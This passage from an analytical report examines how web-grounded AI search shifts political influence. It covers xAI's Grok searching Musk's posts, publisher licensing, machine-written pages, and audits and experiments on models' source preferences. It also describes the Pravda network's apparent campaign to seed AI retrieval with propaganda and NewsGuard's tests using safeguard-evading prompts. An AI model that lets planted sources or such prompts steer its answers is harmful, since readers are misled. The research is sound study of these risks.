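Such figures need a baseline, the distribution of views against which a result counts as slanted, and choosing one is itself partly a value judgment. Comparing models also misses any judgment they share. If every model gave liberty one line out of ten, the model effect would be zero, but every answer would still give liberty little weight.

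## The case that grounding passes influence to other parties

On a third view, any influence a model loses by answering from documents goes to whoever controls what the system finds, not to readers. That could be the company that runs the system, a large publisher or a propaganda network. If every model retrieves the same four pages on compulsory voting, whoever wrote those pages, or got them to the top of the results, has influenced every answer.

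This view assumes that answers follow the retrieved documents, which experiments can test. It also assumes that particular parties can affect which documents a system finds. There is good evidence of this for some parties but little for others.

### The company that runs the system

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The app displayed the model's reasoning, which included a search of the social network X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, xAI's owner. Grok then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

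Willison did not think that xAI had told Grok to do this. Grok readily repeated its standing instructions, which did not mention Musk and told it to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. When asked whom "one" should support instead, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides.

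xAI's explanation was much the same. As Willison reported on 15 July, the company said that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another new instruction told the model to avoid searching when people asked about its identity or preferences, and to trust its own knowledge and values. In other words, xAI dealt with an overly influential source by sending such questions back to the model's prior.

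The case only partly supports the third view. Musk's posts probably affected the answer, but only because Grok searched for them, and a model that searched differently would have read something else. The case therefore also supports the view that a model's judgments still affect its answers through its choice of sources.

A company can also change answers more directly, by editing the model's instructions. According to The Decoder, the New York Times tested Grok and found that xAI's changes to its instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July 2025. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

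In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US midterm races. It asked each question three times, with search switched on and an instruction to name one candidate. Both models refused hundreds of times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026) reports that when they chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers and Grok picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038.

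The models also used different sources. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, notes that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and X in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

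Parikh then switched search off for a sample of 30 races. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused to pick in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean comes from its training, while Grok's comes from what it searches for. If that is right, search gave Grok a strong stance on questions it otherwise mostly declined to answer.

A larger run without search covered all 479 races, and Grok refused all three times in 441 of them. But as 林承志 points out, those questions also listed the candidates' names and parties, so the missing search results may not be the only reason for the refusals. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (several hundred words) of text that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so they couldn't tell whether Grok's searches reflected its training or an instruction from the company. OpenAI objected that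 the test used its developer interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the question.

### Publishers and licensing deals

OpenAI has deals to use material from the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, three of the four sources that GPT relied on most in Convovo's test. That overlap is weak evidence that the deals affect citations, because a large news agency and a huge discussion site would probably rank well on US elections without a deal. A better test would compare a publisher's share of citations before and after a deal with that of a similar publisher that never signed one.

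The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* argues that licensing has not made retrieval accurate and has only given inaccurate answers an "appearance of legitimacy". Its complaint is about accuracy, but a respected publisher's name could also make an answer more persuasive, even if the answer misuses the publisher's reporting.

Publishers can also give up influence by blocking AI companies' crawlers. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, cite earlier research showing that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than sites that carry misinformation do. A newspaper may have good commercial reasons for blocking them, but the system will then get its account of the same event from another source. Licensing deals could improve the overall mix of sources by giving publishers a financial reason to let crawlers in, but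 they might still put smaller publishers without an offer at a disadvantage.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political campaign strategists have also begun publishing more material online in the hope of getting more favourable answers from chatbots. It carried a warning that the tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

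The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It put out roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone visits it; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the articles were intended for AI systems. It published its test of ten chatbots as *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

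Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test a few weeks later and got much lower figures.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 151 (about 34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two teams found links to the network at fairly similar rates. Their results differ mainly in how often chatbots repeated the claims, and much of that gap probably comes from differences in their questions and scoring.

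NewsGuard asked about each of 15 false claims neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone deliberately trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. So 150 of the 450 answers were responses to hostile requests, which would account for almost the entire result if they had all succeeded. But six of the ten chatbots also repeated the false claim that Zelensky had banned Truth Social when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", as a misinformed person might well ask. NewsGuard defends its leading and hostile prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, arguing that real users often arrive with assumptions or agendas.

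NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Three of their 13 questions were about stories that major outlets had widely debunked, and these are presumably easier for a chatbot to get right. They also tested fewer chatbots, four in all. Gemini did worst, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

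The teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames a deliberate campaign to influence AI. Alyukov and colleagues mostly blame "data voids", topics that few good sources cover. Of the 34 answers in their study that linked to the network, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from questions Alyukov's team had written to match details found only in Pravda stories. If the network had broadly influenced the chatbots, the team would have expected links across all kinds of questions.

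These explanations are compatible, as Lawfare suggests in describing how disinformation can exploit data voids. The network's intentions don't matter much to who has influence, because if only one party has written about a subject, that party supplies the answer.

Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third included the Pravda sites among "conflicting reports". Those answers may be more worrying for anyone interested in values, because they treat an invented story as one side of a legitimate disagreement.

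Web access seems to have made this sort of influence easier at first. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that chatbots were spreading false claims at twice the rate of a year earlier. During that year, companies had given them web access and made them refuse less often. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about newer Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They failed less often than search engines, which counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries on search pages did worse than both.

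All these tests concern false statements, not value judgments. An invented story about corruption could still sway a person deciding whether their country should keep arming Ukraine. A propagandist could also use only accurate but one-sided documents, like those in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

### Pages that models wrote

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different web pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154. A detection program classified about 16% of those as machine-written. The share ranged from about 7% of ChatGPT's sources to about 28% of Copilot's.

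The true figure may be higher, because the program missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. It made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. None of the 200 flagged pages that the researchers checked disclosed the use of AI. Most of the machine-written pages came from sites that the chatbots rarely cited, although some were on government sites. The audit did not test whether these pages were inaccurate or changed the answers.

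Pages written by models complicate all three views. The hopeful view assumes that a value judgment in a source came from a person or an institution. If a model wrote a page on compulsory voting, an answer that cites it may pass on that model's weighing of turnout against liberty, and the link will suggest that somebody else did the weighing. Researchers who compared only the answering models would miss this, because they would count the other model's influence as an effect of the source.

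xAI has its own machine-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which Musk launched in October 2025 as a corrective to Wikipedia's alleged left-wing bias. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages with Grokipedia's versions. According to Euronews (2026), the Grokipedia articles on religion, history, literature and art cited more right-leaning outlets, but the two encyclopedias had similar political leanings overall. People can suggest corrections to Grokipedia. However, CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok has become the main source of suggested edits as well as the one approving them.

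### Whether this is better than influence by the model

Influence over sources is at least spread among more people than influence over models. A few companies make the leading models, while the answers that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected cited 7,675 different sites, and the 25 most popular received less than a quarter of the citations. But the people who publish a lot tend to have money, spare time or a cause, so they don't represent the public as a whole, and a few search companies still rank their work.

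Influence through sources is also easier to see and often easier to correct. Willison could watch Grok search for Musk's posts, and xAI had changed its instructions within four days of his article. GPT's preference for Democrats, which persisted without search, can't be traced to a source in this way and presumably requires retraining to remove. Still, readers can't tell from a link whether it is there because of a licensing deal, a hidden instruction or a lack of anything better. Corrections also don't always last. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then, The Decoder reports, began citing the network's social media posts.

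The parties that gain influence differ most in how accountable they are. The Associated Press has editors whose names are public, and a hospital has an ethics committee. The Pravda network publishes through a changing set of websites and has no reason to answer complaints from the people it misleads.

Passing influence to other parties is probably an improvement where several identifiable institutions have written about a subject and critics can challenge them, as with compulsory voting in most democracies. It probably makes things worse on obscure subjects, where the least accountable publishers may be the only ones who have written anything.

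Supporters of grounding tend to overlook that limiting a model's influence over its answers also limits its ability to screen out propaganda. In NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that the reported figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. It used its own judgment about which sources to believe. A model with no influence over its answers would have passed the figures on.

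The three views predict different answers to six factual questions. The hopeful view and the view that influence passes to others predict the same answer to several of them, because both imply that models will follow their documents.

| Question | Value judgments leave the model | They stay, but hidden | Influence passes to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source mix | About as balanced as ordinary search | Differs from model to model | Favours whoever controls access or publishes most |
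| Source choice | Models pick by relevance and quality | Models favour certain publishers or positions | Ranking and supply matter more than the model |
| Documents against model | Answers follow the documents | The model's prior still shows | Answers follow even one-sided documents |
| Summarizing | Summaries keep the sources' proportions | Models drop and stress different things | Summaries carry over the sources' slant |
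| Citations | Cited pages are the ones the model used | Models attach citations to answers they already had | Models really use the cited pages, including bad ones |
| Readers | Enough people check links to catch errors | Readers mistake the model's weighing for reporting | Readers rarely check, and move towards the sources' views |

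## Is AI search more slanted in its sources than ordinary search?

Whether a set of sources counts as slanted can depend on the baseline researchers compare it with. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tried several baselines on the same data in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*. In the week before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, they had automated browsers in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal send neutral queries, such as "european parliament elections", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They asked two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, longer questions. They counted how often the results named parties or politicians from each of five groups, ranging from the radical left to the radical right.

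### What a fair share of attention would be

The simplest baseline gives every group an equal share, here 20% each. It suits someone who thinks voters should hear about all the options before they choose. But in Ireland, where few people vote for the radical right, it gives that group as much room as the mainstream right. The 20% figure also depends on the choice to sort the parties into five groups.

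A second baseline is each group's share of the vote at the previous election, in 2019. This favours established parties, since a party founded in 2020 should get no mentions by this measure. Opinion polls are more up to date, but they still tie attention to popularity, so little-known parties would stay little known. The last baseline is each group's share of coverage in popular news outlets. Using it means treating editors' judgments about what is newsworthy as neutral. In every country except Poland, the news media already gave the radical right more attention than was proportional to its electoral strength.

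Google over-mentioned the radical right by all these standards. The group's share of mentions was 32 percentage points above its 2019 vote share, 30 points above its polling and 17 points above its share of news coverage. ChatGPT over-mentioned the radical right compared with past votes and polls, but not compared with news coverage. Whether ChatGPT was slanted therefore depends on whether mentions should match electoral support or news coverage.

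Older research avoided these choices by comparing search engines with one another. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi pooled the results of several engines and defined bias as a departure from the pooled average. This method doesn't require deciding how much attention a party deserves, but it can't detect a slant that all the engines share. It would have missed most of what Damião and colleagues found, because in Europe all four engines over-mentioned the radical right.

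It would have done better with their American data, which they collected in the week before the 2024 presidential election. When they asked about the most important election issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results were ones that mattered more to Republican voters, while the other three engines were roughly balanced. (A lot of this came from one topic, the economy. Without it, the figure was 62%.)

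Ordinary search is the natural baseline for AI search because most people would otherwise use it. But an AI system that matched Google's results exactly would also share any slant in them.

### What ordinary search shows people

Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's first inauguration and recorded their Google results through a browser extension. They scored websites by who shared links to them on Twitter. Scores run from -1, for a site that only registered Democrats shared, to +1, for a site that only registered Republicans shared, and a site that both shared in equal proportion gets 0. They found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which a search engine shows people more of what they already agree with.

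They did find that results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than results near the top, so Google's ranking moved the average to the right. To account for position, the team averages the scores from the top of the page down to each result, then averages those averages. Suppose three links score +0.3, 0 and -0.6, from top to bottom. Their plain average is -0.1, but the running averages are +0.3, +0.15 and -0.1, so the weighted score is about +0.12. In the reverse order, the same links would score -0.33, so a search engine can change a page's lean just by reordering its links.

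A score of 0 does not mean that an outlet is neutral. The Washington Post scores -0.23 and the New York Times -0.26 because Democrats share them more than Republicans do. Google tends to return large national outlets like these, and the researchers warn that an average slightly below zero is not evidence of left-wing bias.

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) compared what Google showed people with what they did next. Nature published the study in 2023, and Northeastern University gives the final samples as 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020. The table, from the 2022 version, shows the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats on the same scale from -1 to +1.

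| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in Google search results was close to the distance between the Washington Post and the New York Times, while the gap in the sites people visited was about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in people's queries and in characteristics such as age largely explained the small gap in search results.

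In ordinary search, much of the partisan slant in what people read comes from what they type and what they click. An AI search model largely makes both choices for them, since it usually writes the query and then picks the pages.

As a check on their results, Minici and colleagues told three models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, old or young, and male or female. None of these descriptions significantly changed which outlets the models linked to. If today's systems behave the same way, a strong Republican and a strong Democrat who ask the same question will get much the same sources, whereas on a results page they would have clicked on different ones. This could make people's reading less partisan. But any slant in the system's selection would then reach both of them, and neither could correct it by skipping a link.

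The slant of the sources also depends on the query. Conference notes on snurb.info describe an audit of about 305,000 Google and Bing results from before the 2024 US election. Right-leaning outlets were prominent for queries about Republican topics, usually a politician's name, and left-leaning outlets for queries about Democratic or neutral topics. A model that looked up only one of two candidates could easily end up with a one-sided set of outlets, even if the search engine treated both names the same way.

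### Which outlets AI search cites

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from a website where people compare AI search systems side by side. (This is not the Yang who led *Factual Yet One-Sided*.) The citations came from answers given between March and May 2025 by twelve models from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. About 9% of the citations led to news sites. Yang scored the political leaning of most of those sites using the same kind of Twitter sharing data, and classed sites scoring between -0.33 and +0.33 as centre.

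Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 14.5% from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received 0.8%, 1.2% and 0.3%. The rest went to centrist outlets, which on this scale include the New York Times and CNN.

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The figures are certainly lopsided, but the study did not put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, and earlier audits had found a left lean in Google's results too. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the figures don't show what the models cite on a question like compulsory voting. The scores also come from American Twitter users. The Chinese portal Sina and the Russian news site RBC are scored as left-leaning, though neither has an obvious connection to American liberalism, and together they make up 2.8 of Perplexity's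 23.6 percentage points.

The outlets cited differed greatly between companies. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. OpenAI's models relied on a few outlets, with Reuters alone receiving 22.8% of their news citations, while Perplexity's most-cited outlet, the BBC, received 3.2%. The Associated Press, which has a deal with OpenAI, received 12.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 2.0% from Google's and 0.9% from Perplexity's. This difference is somewhat better evidence that licensing affects citations than a high share in one company's answers would be, but it is not conclusive.

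Minici and colleagues compared AI systems with a conventional service, Google News. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. GPT linked to an average of 11 outlets per topic, Claude to 13 and Gemini to 15, compared with about 20 for Google News, though Gemini's difference was not statistically significant. According to ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, GPT's and Claude's outlets were further right than those of Google News, and Gemini's were slightly further left. All three models gave less prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian. Claude linked more to official and campaigning organisations, including the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union.

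These results are compatible with Yang's. To use invented figures, if Google News had an average score of -0.3 and a model had -0.2, the model would be left of center but to the right of Google News. Yang also describes a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries to Google News and to a tool that combined GPT-4o with a news service. The tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning than those of Google News, but also less relevant and more often of low quality.

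### How far Google's AI answers depart from Google Search

Google offers ordinary results, AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot, so researchers can compare ordinary and AI search within one company. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put 11,500 queries to all three on 7 and 8 December 2025. They measured the overlap between two lists of pages by dividing the number of pages in both lists by the number in either. For example, two lists of nine pages that share three contain fifteen different pages, so their overlap is 0.2.

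The average overlap with ordinary results was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less with each other, at 0.11, although Google builds AI Overviews with a Gemini model. Some of the difference is chance, because repeating a query also returns somewhat different pages, but two runs of AI Overviews still had an overlap of 0.66.

Switching from Google's ordinary search to Bing probably changes a person's sources more than switching to Google's AI answers. On a second measure of overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list, AI Overviews scored 0.23 against Google's ordinary results and Gemini scored 0.21. Bing scored 0.14 in a smaller test with 100 queries. Even when the pages differ, they may come from outlets with the same leaning. Grossman and colleagues did not measure partisan lean.

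They did find one clear reason for the differences. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and NPR, all of which use a setting that keeps their pages out of Gemini's training and its grounded answers. These outlets would therefore be missing however the model selected its sources. Google says that the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, but they too were less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that use it.

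The researchers also asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up at the last election, was known for. Media Bias/Fact Check rated about half of the sources returned. Among the rated sources, 10.6% of those from ordinary search had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. AI Overviews drew more than ordinary search on the New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press. Gemini drew more on the fan-written site Fandom and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model.

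On 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, the two AI products differed much more. AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Gemini's answers. This is a change for readers, because an ordinary results page doesn't begin with a verdict of its own. But Grossman and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages took the same side, so the verdicts may have come from the sources or from the model.

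Several other audits examined when AI answers appear and where they send people, but left open whether their sources are slanted. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian analysis of more than 17,000 results from April to June 2025. Nearly half of the searches on politics and news produced an AI Overview. The summaries were fullest for political issues, where they often lacked prominent links next to the text. When Google declined to produce a summary, the search was usually about a politician or a sensitive topic, and Google did not explain why. A search on compulsory voting would therefore probably produce a long explanation in which readers couldn't easily tell which source each claim came from.

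The campaign group AlgorithmWatch studied Google's AI Overviews before the September 2026 elections in three German states: Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. Reuter (2026), in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, reports that the group mainly found it hard to understand when Google shows which AI results. In *KI und Demokratie*, AlgorithmWatch staff members Spielkamp and Helming (2026) also criticise the limited choice of sources and write that some summaries amounted to a kind of voting recommendation.

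States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six US states from late 2025 and early 2026. Fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a finding by the company Forum AI that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer failed if it had any one of these faults, so the figure doesn't show how many answers were slanted.

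### Why the audits point in different directions

The audits that compared AI systems with a baseline measured different things.

| Audit | AI systems | What it measured | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damião and colleagues | ChatGPT and Copilot, 2024 | Parties and issues named | Equal shares, votes, polls, news coverage | ChatGPT over-mentioned Europe's radical right by three of the four |
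| Yang | OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, March to May 2025 | Lean of cited outlets | The middle of the scale | Left of the middle |
| Minici and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Gemini, May 2025 | Lean of linked outlets | Google News | GPT and Claude further right, Gemini slightly further left |
| Grossman and colleagues | AI Overviews and Gemini, December 2025 | Pages cited and their credibility | Google Search | Mostly different pages, slightly less credible on politicians |

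Measuring an outlet's political lean is different from counting the parties it mentions. Suppose a left-leaning German newspaper runs the headline "Why the AfD is a danger to democracy", about the country's main radical-right party. An audit of outlets would count this as a left-leaning source, and Damião and colleagues would count it as a mention of the radical right. In principle, every mention of the radical right in their data could come from a newspaper that opposes it.

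Damião and colleagues accept that many of the mentions may be hostile or come from left-leaning outlets, since they did not measure tone. But they argue that visibility helps parties, particularly the radical right, whether the coverage is friendly or not. If so, their count measures something that outlet scores do not. Visibility matters for issues too, since a results page about immigration may lead a voter to weigh different values than a page about healthcare, even if every article on both is fair.

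Their study is much better evidence about search engines than about AI search. It includes about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers, and the systems date from 2024. Its version of ChatGPT had no access to the web, so its answers were not grounded and are evidence only of the model's prior. Copilot did have access, and its answers on American election issues closely resembled the results of Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, with a slight lean towards Democratic concerns that was not statistically significant. That fits the idea that a grounded chatbot takes on the balance of the search engine behind it, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

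The search engines' preference for the radical right also has no agreed explanation. The researchers suggest that pages about it may attract more visits, more people may search for it, its supporters may be better at getting pages ranked highly, or the companies may have adjusted their algorithms. The first two explanations are partly circular, because people tend to visit and search for what they have already seen.

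The available evidence does not clearly show that AI search is more slanted than ordinary search. AI search uses different sources, and some systems draw on fewer outlets, but the partisan shift was not all in one direction. Two systems' sources were to the right of Google News's, and a third's were slightly to the left. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

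On partisan lean, the evidence therefore fits the hopeful prediction that AI search would be about as balanced as ordinary search fairly well. But the outlets people see depend on which company's AI search they use, which is what we would expect if judgments stay hidden in the system. The audits can't show how much of that difference comes from the models, because none of them tested different models on the same search results.

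## Do the model's own preferences decide which sources it uses?

The audits could not isolate the model's part in choosing sources, but researchers can do so by giving a model documents directly and changing only the publisher's name. If the name affects which documents the model chooses, the model has a source preference, meaning it tends to favour material because of who published it. Such a preference could shape an answer on compulsory voting even if the model never stated an opinion about it.

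### What an outlet's name does

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,340 questions about events in 2024, such as "What is Trump's current stance on abortion?" They matched each question with one left-leaning and one right-leaning news article, using labels from AllSides, a website that rates the political bias of news. Both articles could answer the question, and annotators who compared 50 of the pairs judged the two equally relevant 94% of the time. Each model was given both articles and wrote an answer with citations, then did so again with the articles in reverse order.

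The researchers then calculated a Citation Preference Index (CPI) from L and R, the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles:

CPI = (L - R) / (L + R) × 100%.

An even split of citations has a CPI of 0, and a model that cited only left-leaning articles would have a CPI of 100, so the left-leaning share of citations is (100 + CPI) / 2 percent.

| Model | CPI | Left-leaning share | Right-leaning share |
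|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.69 | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64 | 55.3% | 44.7% |

Even the highest score means about 55 citations to 45, which is too small a difference to notice in a single answer. But all five models leaned the same way, by more than chance would explain, and a small lean could add up over millions of answers. The index doesn't measure the content of the answers, and a model could cite a left-leaning newspaper for a date and a right-leaning one for the main argument.

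To find out whether the articles' text or the outlets' names caused the lean, Dai and colleagues removed the names and then swapped them. If the text and the names each add separately to the score, removing the names should remove their effect, and swapping them should reverse it. The results roughly fitted this pattern. Removing the names left only a slight lean to the left, and swapping them moved the score about as far again in the same direction, almost completely reversing the models' preference. The models were also much better at identifying an outlet's politics than an article's. GPT-4o classified 99.8% of cases correctly from the outlet's name alone, but only 64% from the text alone.

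Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models from six providers two versions of each story, with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which version had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models in particular favoured some outlets over others, and models with strong preferences mostly favoured the same ones.

They then used real articles about 3,855 events, also from AllSides. For each event, a model read one article each from the left, centre and right, and had to choose one. Showing the outlets' names increased the skew against right-leaning articles in most of the larger models. When the researchers put the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets on right-leaning articles, the models kept choosing those names, and so chose the right-leaning articles.

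Khan and colleagues' results suggest that when a model keeps choosing left-leaning stories, it is mostly because it favours the outlets, not because it agrees with the stories. If so, it should also readily choose a right-wing argument, such as one against compulsory voting, when a favoured newspaper prints it. But if right-wing arguments appear mainly in right-leaning outlets, a model that avoids those outlets will still leave out many of those arguments.

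### When the better item comes from the wrong place

In both experiments the researchers chose the documents. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead let 12 newer and older models run live web searches for 4,822 requests. The requests were for products, hotels and academic papers, so the results are not about values. But they do show whether a source preference persists when the model does its own searching and some items really are better than others.

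Song and colleagues compared how 12 models chose between search results from different websites that met the same user requirements. A separate model judged which requirements each result met, without seeing which website it came from. The researchers also rotated every list so that each result appeared once in each position. All the models preferred some websites and avoided others. Every model preferred Walmart, while only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while half avoided Expedia.

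The researchers next compared items where one met one requirement fewer than the other. For example, someone might want a blue cotton shirt for under $30, and find one shop's shirt that meets all three requirements and another's that isn't cotton. They counted only the cases in which the model selected one item and not the other. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the worse item won 68% of the time. In the reverse case it won 2% of the time, and when the model had no clear preference between the websites, 19%. (These are medians across models and types of request.)

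Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which websites counted as preferred, and this may have exaggerated the contrast. The preferred websites' items may also have had advantages that the list of requirements missed. But a separate test supports the finding. The researchers swapped the website labels on pairs of items without changing the text, and models selected the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a preferred label. The difference was 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, although for hotels it was not clearly above zero in every model.

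Song and colleagues also showed how a model could acquire such a preference. They invented shops and trained three models to choose the better of two products. If one shop's label was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. If the share was 50%, the models showed almost no preference. So a model can learn something true about a source and then rely on it in cases where it no longer helps. Training that rewards accurate news answers could teach a model to favour certain newspapers, and it might then favour them on questions where people disagree about something other than accuracy.

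Models largely share these preferences, so comparing one model with another would mostly miss them. In field audits, different companies' systems cite very different outlets, but the similarity between models suggests that these differences come more from the companies' search systems and publisher deals than from their models' preferences.

### What reduces the preference

Telling a model to be fair doesn't seem to work. Dai and colleagues tried two instructions, one to keep the answer and citations unbiased and another to analyse each document's possible political bias before answering. In nearly all cases, both strengthened the leftward lean. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which did little and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Perhaps such instructions draw more attention to the outlets' names, but neither study established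 why this happens.

Models follow instructions to prioritise something more readily than instructions to avoid bias. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. An operator who wants balanced answers about compulsory voting might do better to ask for two sources on each side than to ask for no bias, although this means deciding that the two sides deserve equal space.

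Hiding the names works better, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. In Song and colleagues' searches, restoring hidden web addresses and source names raised the preference score of favoured websites by an average of 5.8 percentage points and lowered that of avoided ones by 5.9. In most models, the web address accounted for over 80% of the change. But Dai and colleagues warn that hiding publishers' names also removes a useful sign of credibility. For example, it would make it harder for a model to identify pages from the Pravda network.

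A third approach is to give the model the information it would otherwise infer from the shop's name. Song and colleagues noticed that when a product page didn't give a price, models' explanations for choosing a preferred shop sometimes cited its usually low prices. In pairs where both products met the same requirements, five models chose the preferred shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same price to both pages reduced this by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price barely reduced the preference, while telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points.

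For factual claims in the news, the equivalent would be to show the model how a study was done, so that it has less need to rely on who reported it. This is harder for value judgments, because supplying a missing figure would not settle how much weight a newspaper's argument about liberty deserves.

### How models word their own searches

A model's preferences can also affect a search before it returns anything, since the model usually writes the query. Much of the evidence on this comes from marketing specialists who want AI systems to cite their clients. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* collects several of their measurements. One consultancy found that 64% of the queries GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in response to about 4,000 prompts used "site:", which limits a search to a particular website or type of website. "Official" and "gov" were also among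 the most common terms. Another firm found "site:" in about 23% of queries, up from 0.3% before GPT-5.6 became ChatGPT's default. The two firms may have collected the queries differently, but both found a large increase.

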